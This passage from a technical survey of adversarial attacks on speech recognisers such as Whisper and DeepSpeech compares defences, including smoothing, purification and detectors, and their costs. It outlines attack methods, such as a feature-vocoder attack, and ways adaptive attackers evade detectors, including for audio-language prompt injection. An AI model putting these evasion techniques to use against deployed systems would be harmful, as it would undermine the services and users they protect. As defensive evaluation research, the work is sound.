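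Shah and colleagues compare female and male speakers using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of women's WER to men's, so a value of 1 means that the WER for women is twice that for men. On average, the models did worse for women on LibriSpeech and the Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men on TEDLIUM, Common Voice and recorded meetings. These results do not support the paper's statement that most models are less robust for women.

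Whisper large-v2's WER on LibriSpeech rose significantly more for women than for men under attack. Shah and colleagues find this surprising because the attack does not target any part of the spectrum, but PGD puts energy wherever the gradients are largest, which may well differ between higher and lower voices. The samples are small, with 20 women and 20 men in LibriSpeech and only 6 women and 10 men in TEDLIUM. Testing whether attacks affect groups unequally requires many more speakers, and evaluators should report each group's rise over clean speech as well as the ratio.

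### Newer models

As of December 2026, the benchmark appears to have no later version, and there appear to be no published attack tests of the newer Canary and Parakeet models. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports tests with added music and noise, in which the WER was 5.1% for Canary and 4.8% for Parakeet when the noise was as strong as the speech. These results are weak evidence of robustness to attacks, because the models' predecessors also did well in noise and the per-recording attack still raised their WERs by more than 60 points.

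*Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the newest comparison across architectures, measures how well attacks computed on Whisper-small transfer to other models. Its feature-based attack produced a WER of 53.0% on Whisper-large, 42.1% on a Wav2Vec2 model and 39.8% on a HuBERT model. Ordinary waveform attacks often left the last two, both CTC models, close to their clean WER. Because every perturbation came from a Whisper model, the lower figures for Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT may only reflect how much those models differ from Whisper. An up-to-date ranking of robustness would require strong white-box attacks tuned separately for each model.

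## What defences recover and what they cost

An attacker computes a perturbation for a specific waveform and model, so a defender can try to disrupt it by changing either. Randomised smoothing, the defence with the most theory behind it, adds random noise to every recording before transcribing it. Other defences filter the audio, rebuild it with a generative model, or try to detect and reject attacked recordings.

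### Adding noise and combining the transcripts

To smooth an image classifier, a defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label the classifier outputs most often. A perturbation then has to change the label for most of the noisy copies instead of just one input.

Voting works for labels because there are few of them, but a transcript can be any sentence. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of getting each word right under the noise, independently of the others. It then transcribes a 20-word sentence correctly in only 0.08% of the noisy copies, and nearly all the wrong transcripts differ from one another. When Olivier and Raj tried voting in 2021 with noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 copies typically produced 100 different transcripts.

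They therefore voted on words using ROVER, a program that combines the outputs of several recognisers. ROVER aligns the words in the transcripts, partly by when each word occurs, and keeps the most frequent word in each position. If three noisy copies give "turn it of", "burn it off" and "turn at off", the result is "turn it off", which is not among the three.

The table shows what the noise cost DeepSpeech 2 on speech that nobody had attacked, with σ = 0.02.

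| Method | WER |
|---|---|
| No noise | 9.7% |
| One noisy copy | 63% |
| Majority vote over 100 copies | 69% |
| Average of the model's scores over 100 copies | 62% |
| ROVER over 16 copies | 50% |
| One noisy copy, model fine-tuned on noisy speech | 16% |
| ROVER over 16 copies, model fine-tuned on noisy speech | 12% |

Fine-tuning on noisy speech helped far more than voting, which added almost no protection. On the 100 recordings that Olivier and Raj attacked with PGD at 35 dB, the fine-tuned model had a WER of 35% with one noisy copy and 34% with 16. Without an attack, voting lowered the WER from 19% to 14%, so it mainly repairs errors that the defence itself causes.

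The complete defence lowered the WER under attack from 63% to 34% at 35 dB, and from 100% to 60% at 25 dB. In these tests, PGD accounted for the defence's noise by averaging its gradients over 16 random draws at each step. Without the averaging, the WER at 35 dB was only 29%. The paper's abstract calls the strongest defence robust to "all attacks that use inaudible noise". This claim fits the results for the targeted attack, which needed an SNR of 8 dB instead of 27 dB, but not those for the untargeted attack, which more than doubled the WER at 35 dB.

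### What a certified radius guarantees

Smoothing also allows a proof. If a classifier gives the same label to a share p of the noisy copies, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Adding a perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖₂. In the worst case, a flat boundary lies directly across the path of the shift, with every wrongly labelled point beyond it. The share of copies with the original label then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R.

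Olivier and Raj extended this to speech with a yes-or-no test of whether a transcript's WER against a reference sentence is below a chosen limit. If a share p of the noisy copies pass, more than half will still pass under any perturbation smaller than R. The reference is the model's own combined transcript, so the guarantee is that the output will stay similar, even if it was originally wrong.

The certified radius is small in practice because the defender must estimate p by sampling. Even if 10,000 sampled copies all agree, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 99.93%, which limits R to 3.2σ. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified classifiers of spoken keywords and environmental sounds this way in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*. Their median radius at σ = 0.02 was 0.064, which equals this limit.

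For the earlier ten-second recording, whose norm is 20, a radius of 0.064 corresponds to an SNR of 50 dB. The attacks at 40 dB had a radius of 0.20, three times as large. More sampling would hardly help, since even if ten million copies all agreed, the guarantee would extend only to 46 dB. Certifying 40 dB with 10,000 copies would need noise with an amplitude of about 0.063, which is louder than the speech.

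The computation needed for certification by randomized smoothing is also out of proportion to the benefit. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, put it at tens of thousands of passes through the model per input. Their faster method cuts this by nearly a factor of ten, but they demonstrated it on image classifiers. Olivier and Raj considered certification infeasible for a large speech model and reported no certified transcripts.

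Many attacks fall outside the guarantee. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, describes the guarantee as covering additive perturbations. An L∞ attack is additive, but if it can change each of n samples by up to ε, its L2 norm can reach ε√n. In the ten-second example, the certificate therefore covers all such attacks only when ε is at most 0.00016, which is about five steps of the 16-bit scale and roughly a tenth of the smallest L∞ radius that Olivier and Raj used against Whisper. Reverberation is much further outside the guarantee, since the single floor reflection at half amplitude has an L2 norm of 10, more than 150 times the certified radius.

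Even within a certificate's scope, the meaning of its radius depends on clip length and on where the noise is added. Park and colleagues obtained the same median radius, 0.008, for two sets of recordings at σ = 0.0025, but this radius corresponded to 84 dB for one-second keywords and 91 dB for five-second environmental sounds. The 7 dB difference is due entirely to clip length. A defender who adds the noise to spectral features certifies changes to those features, and the result does not translate into a waveform radius.

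Clipping the audio after adding noise also makes the certificate apply to the clipping step and the classifier together, rather than to the classifier alone. In one test, clipping lowered the share of keywords that were both correct and certified from 92% to 80%. Most of that loss probably came from damage to the speech. The reported SNRs imply that Park and colleagues had scaled the recordings to an RMS amplitude of 1, so a limit of ±1 would cut off many of the peaks.

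### Smoothing on Whisper

Olivier and Raj briefly tried smoothing on Whisper base in 2022.

| Noise added | Clean WER | WER, PGD at 40 dB | WER, PGD at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The defence adds far more noise than the attack does. In the ten-second example, a perturbation at 35 dB has an RMS amplitude of 0.0009, so smoothing noise with σ = 0.02 has 22 times the amplitude and is only 8 dB below the speech. Smoothing helps because Whisper tolerates random noise much better than a computed perturbation, but this tolerance is limited, and all three error rates were worse at σ = 0.03 than at 0.02.

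A perturbation at 35 dB is also far outside the certified radius, so this recovery is an experimental result without a proof. Olivier and Raj do not describe an adaptive version of PGD for the trial. The 2021 comparison with and without gradient averaging suggests that 35.6% is too optimistic if the attack ignored the noise.

Whether smoothing is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. At σ = 0.02, it raises WER by 6.2 percentage points on clean recordings and lowers it by 54.7 points on recordings attacked at 35 dB, so it reduces the average WER only if more than about one recording in ten is attacked. Few transcription services are attacked that often, but a moderation system might accept a higher average WER if its worst errors matter more.

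### Filters, compression and purification

In the 2021 tests, MP3 compression changed DeepSpeech 2's WER only slightly, raising it from 8% to 9% on clean speech and lowering it from 63% to 59% under PGD at 35 dB. It was more useful against the targeted attack, which had to become 11 dB louder. A low-pass filter also does little harm to accuracy on clean speech, and it stopped well over half of the muting prefixes when the attacker had not planned for it.

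Ordinary denoisers are a poor defence against adversarial perturbations because they are trained to remove sounds such as traffic and chatter. *Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) applied three denoising networks to attacked speech. All three raised the SNR from −1.5 dB to more than 7 dB but lowered the scores for quality and intelligibility. The scores improved only after training on attacked speech. Nafez and colleagues found that, with a standard denoiser, CleanUNet, fine-tuned Whisper models still had a WER of 62% to 64% under transferred attacks.

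Purification goes further by regenerating the speech. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns clean recordings into noise. The defender runs only the first few steps of that process, enough to cover the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 900 English sentences, using Carlini and Wagner's attack against DeepSpeech.

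The method adds noise much as smoothing does. The first two steps add variances of about 0.0001 and 0.0002, so the total noise has a standard deviation of about √0.0003, or 0.017, close to the 0.02 used on Whisper. The main difference is the neural network that cleans up afterwards.

Two purification steps reduced the attack's rate of producing its target from 71–94% to zero. Purification did not restore the original words, although Kühne and colleagues describe the result as a complete defence. For long sentences, it lowered the character error rate under attack only from 75% to 60%, and raised the rate on clean speech from 14% to 35%. The attacker in these tests did not know about the purifier.

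Nafez and colleagues ran the same purifier in front of a Whisper model fine-tuned for Polish. The WER was 23.1% on clean speech and 51.8% under transferred attacks. The clean-speech WER was roughly twice the 10.9% measured with CleanUNet.

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced AudioPure, on which Kühne and colleagues based their method. The paper includes adaptive attacks and reports better protection than adversarial training, but for audio classifiers. Its stated limitation is the added time and computation. None of the experiments described here tests purification of whole sentences against an attacker who computes gradients through the purifier.

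### An attack that does not add noise

All these defences assume that an attack adds a small signal to the original waveform. The main attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, from June 2026, instead searches among recordings that a speech generator can produce:

1. A frozen speech encoder, WavLM, turns the recording into a sequence of feature vectors q.
2. The attacker adds a change δ to the features, with a norm of at most 10% of the norm of q.
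3. A frozen vocoder turns the altered features back into a waveform.
4. Whisper-small transcribes the result, and gradient descent adjusts δ to make the correct words less likely.

One penalty discourages features that change abruptly from frame to frame, and another discourages excess energy above 6,000 Hz. The attack takes 50 steps, or about ten seconds per recording.

A vocoder produces speech that sounds like the original without matching it sample by sample, so SNR is as misleading here as it is for reverberation. Ten volunteers could still transcribe the attacked speech with a WER of 5.5%, close to Whisper-small's 4.8% on the clean recordings.

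The table compares the attack's WERs on English speech with those of two waveform attacks. VMI-FGSM combines momentum with gradients averaged over nearby inputs. The attacker computed all three attacks using the undefended Whisper-small.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Feature-vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7–5.9% | 8.1–9.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 67.2–71.3% |
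| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |
| Vote over numerical precisions | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

The adversarially trained models were nearly immune to this PGD attack, but testing them with it alone would overstate their robustness. The feature-vocoder attack made them transcribe about two thirds of the words wrongly, almost as many as the undefended model. Training had made the models robust to certain additive signals, and this did not carry over to altered speech.

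The comparison overstates how well the defences handle waveform attacks, because nobody adapted PGD or VMI-FGSM to the defended models. When Nafez and colleagues attacked adversarially trained models directly, the WER exceeded 50%. The feature-vocoder attack was not adapted either, so it could probably do more damage than the table shows.

The Chinese results in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* are harder to trust. AudioPure's character error rate is 27.7% on clean speech but 6.0% on speech with a muting prefix, an attack that should not improve the transcription.

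A low error rate inside a radius is therefore evidence about only one family of attacks. Evaluators use a radius for convenience, but a real attacker is limited by what listeners notice and can use resynthesis or reverberation instead. Failure inside the radius still proves that a model is vulnerable, but success supports only a specific claim such as "WER of 34% under adaptive L∞ attacks at 35 dB", not a general claim of robustness. To test a broader claim, an evaluator needs at least one strong attack that doesn't work by adding a small signal, with ordinary resynthesised or reverberant speech as a control.

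### Detecting attacks

A detector only has to flag the recording, without recovering the words, and a person or another system can then decide what to do. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues (May 2026) looked for signs of attack inside two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0.

They estimate how many dimensions the vectors around a given vector occupy. On a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a plane it quadruples them, and in D dimensions it multiplies them by 2ᴰ. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

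D = −1 / (average over i < k of log(rᵢ / r_k))

Attacked speech tends to produce higher values, especially in the early layers. Averaging these values over the frames in each of 12 layers gives 12 numbers per recording, which a simple classifier uses to separate attacked speech from speech with ordinary noise.

The table shows the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of attacks. The figure in brackets is the share of attacks that succeeded, meaning they raised the WER by at least 20 points, to 30% or more. One attack raises the CTC loss, and the other pushes the model's final vectors away from their original values.

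| SNR | WavLM, CTC attack | WavLM, vector attack | wav2vec 2.0, CTC attack | wav2vec 2.0, vector attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 1% (80%) | 1% (99%) | 1% (100%) | 15% (33%) |
| 20 dB | 20% (28%) | 0% (73%) | 2% (78%) | 48% (2%) |
| 30 dB | 43% (4%) | 0% (18%) | 5% (10%) | 62% (0%) |
| 40 dB | 60% (1%) | 11% (3%) | 33% (0%) | 69% (0%) |

The last two columns may have their labels swapped, since elsewhere the paper reports that the vector attack did much more damage to wav2vec 2.0 than the CTC attack. Either way, the detector worked best on attacks that spoiled the transcript. The experiment barely tested whether it could catch quiet attacks that work, because almost none of the attacks at 30 or 40 dB succeeded, though stronger attacks do succeed at those levels.

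The test conditions also favoured the detector. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, attack and SNR, none of which a real defender would know in advance. They did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could add a loss term that keeps the 12 numbers near their normal values.

Two other detectors were tested against attackers who knew about them, and both did worse. Pizarro and colleagues run a model at three numerical precisions and flag recordings whose transcripts differ. They measure detection by AUROC, the chance that an attacked recording gets a higher score than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 for ordinary targeted attacks on English speech. When the attacker optimised for all three precisions, it was between 0.47 and 0.48 on German speech, and the perturbations had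 to be only one or two decibels louder.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) presents the other detector, which looks for unusual attention patterns in models that take both audio and text. When an attacker reduced the attack's effect on attention, the detector's recall fell to 0.69, so it missed 31% of attacks. The attacker lost at most 0.10 on the paper's measure of success.

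Combining detection signals may force attackers to use louder perturbations. Pizarro and colleagues added the model's uncertainty about each token, measured separately at each precision, to the detector. Attackers could still evade it, but the segmental SNR of their attacks fell from about 19 or 20 dB to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, which is plainly audible. However, these adaptive attacks ran for 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary ones, so a longer attack might have found quieter perturbations.

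False alarms limit how useful any detector is. Kühne and colleagues flag a recording if purification changes its transcript too much. The method caught 94% to 98% of attacks but also flagged 19% to 24% of clean recordings. If one recording in 1,000 were an attack, a reviewer would face about 200 false alarms for every attack detected.

### Error and computing cost side by side

The next table gives the WER with and without each defence, where both are available. It shows each defence's trade-offs but can't be used to rank the defences, because the models and attacks differ.

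| Defence | Clean WER | WER under attack | Did the attacker know? | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Whisper base | 3.4% → 9.6% | 90.3% → 35.6% at 35 dB | Not described | One transcription per additional noisy copy |
| Smoothing, fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 | 8% → 14% | 63% → 34% at 35 dB | Yes | 16 transcriptions instead of one, and one extra pass through the training data |
| AudioPure, Whisper-small | 4.8% → 6.2% | 61.1% → 8.4% with PGD, 75.4% → 70.9% with the feature-vocoder attack | No | A diffusion model for every recording |
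| Purifier, Whisper medium in Polish | 23.1% with defence | 51.8% with defence, at 27 dB | No | A diffusion model for every recording |
| TransferBreaker, Whisper medium in Polish | 12.0% with defence | 24.2% with defence, at 27 dB | No; 44.1% if yes | None in use, but 13 times the training time |

In tests by Kühne and colleagues, DeepSpeech took 2.2 seconds to transcribe a long sentence on a laptop graphics processor. Purification added 1.7 seconds with one step and 4.8 seconds with five, and their whole detection procedure took 8.4 seconds. The precision-based detector is much faster, taking 0.08 seconds per recording on a data-centre processor, compared with 7.4 seconds for an older detector that keeps adding noise until the transcript changes.

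A service that transcribes mostly harmless recordings bears a defence's extra errors on clean speech and extra computation every day, whether or not anyone attacks it. Adversarial fine-tuning is therefore the easiest of these defences to justify, since nearly all of its burden falls in training. Smoothing is easier to add to an existing model, but even the lower of the two noise levels tested on Whisper nearly tripled the error rate on clean speech. The filters and precision changes, which need little computation, are reasonable extra obstacles, as long as nobody treats their results against uninformed attackers as evidence of protection against informed ones.
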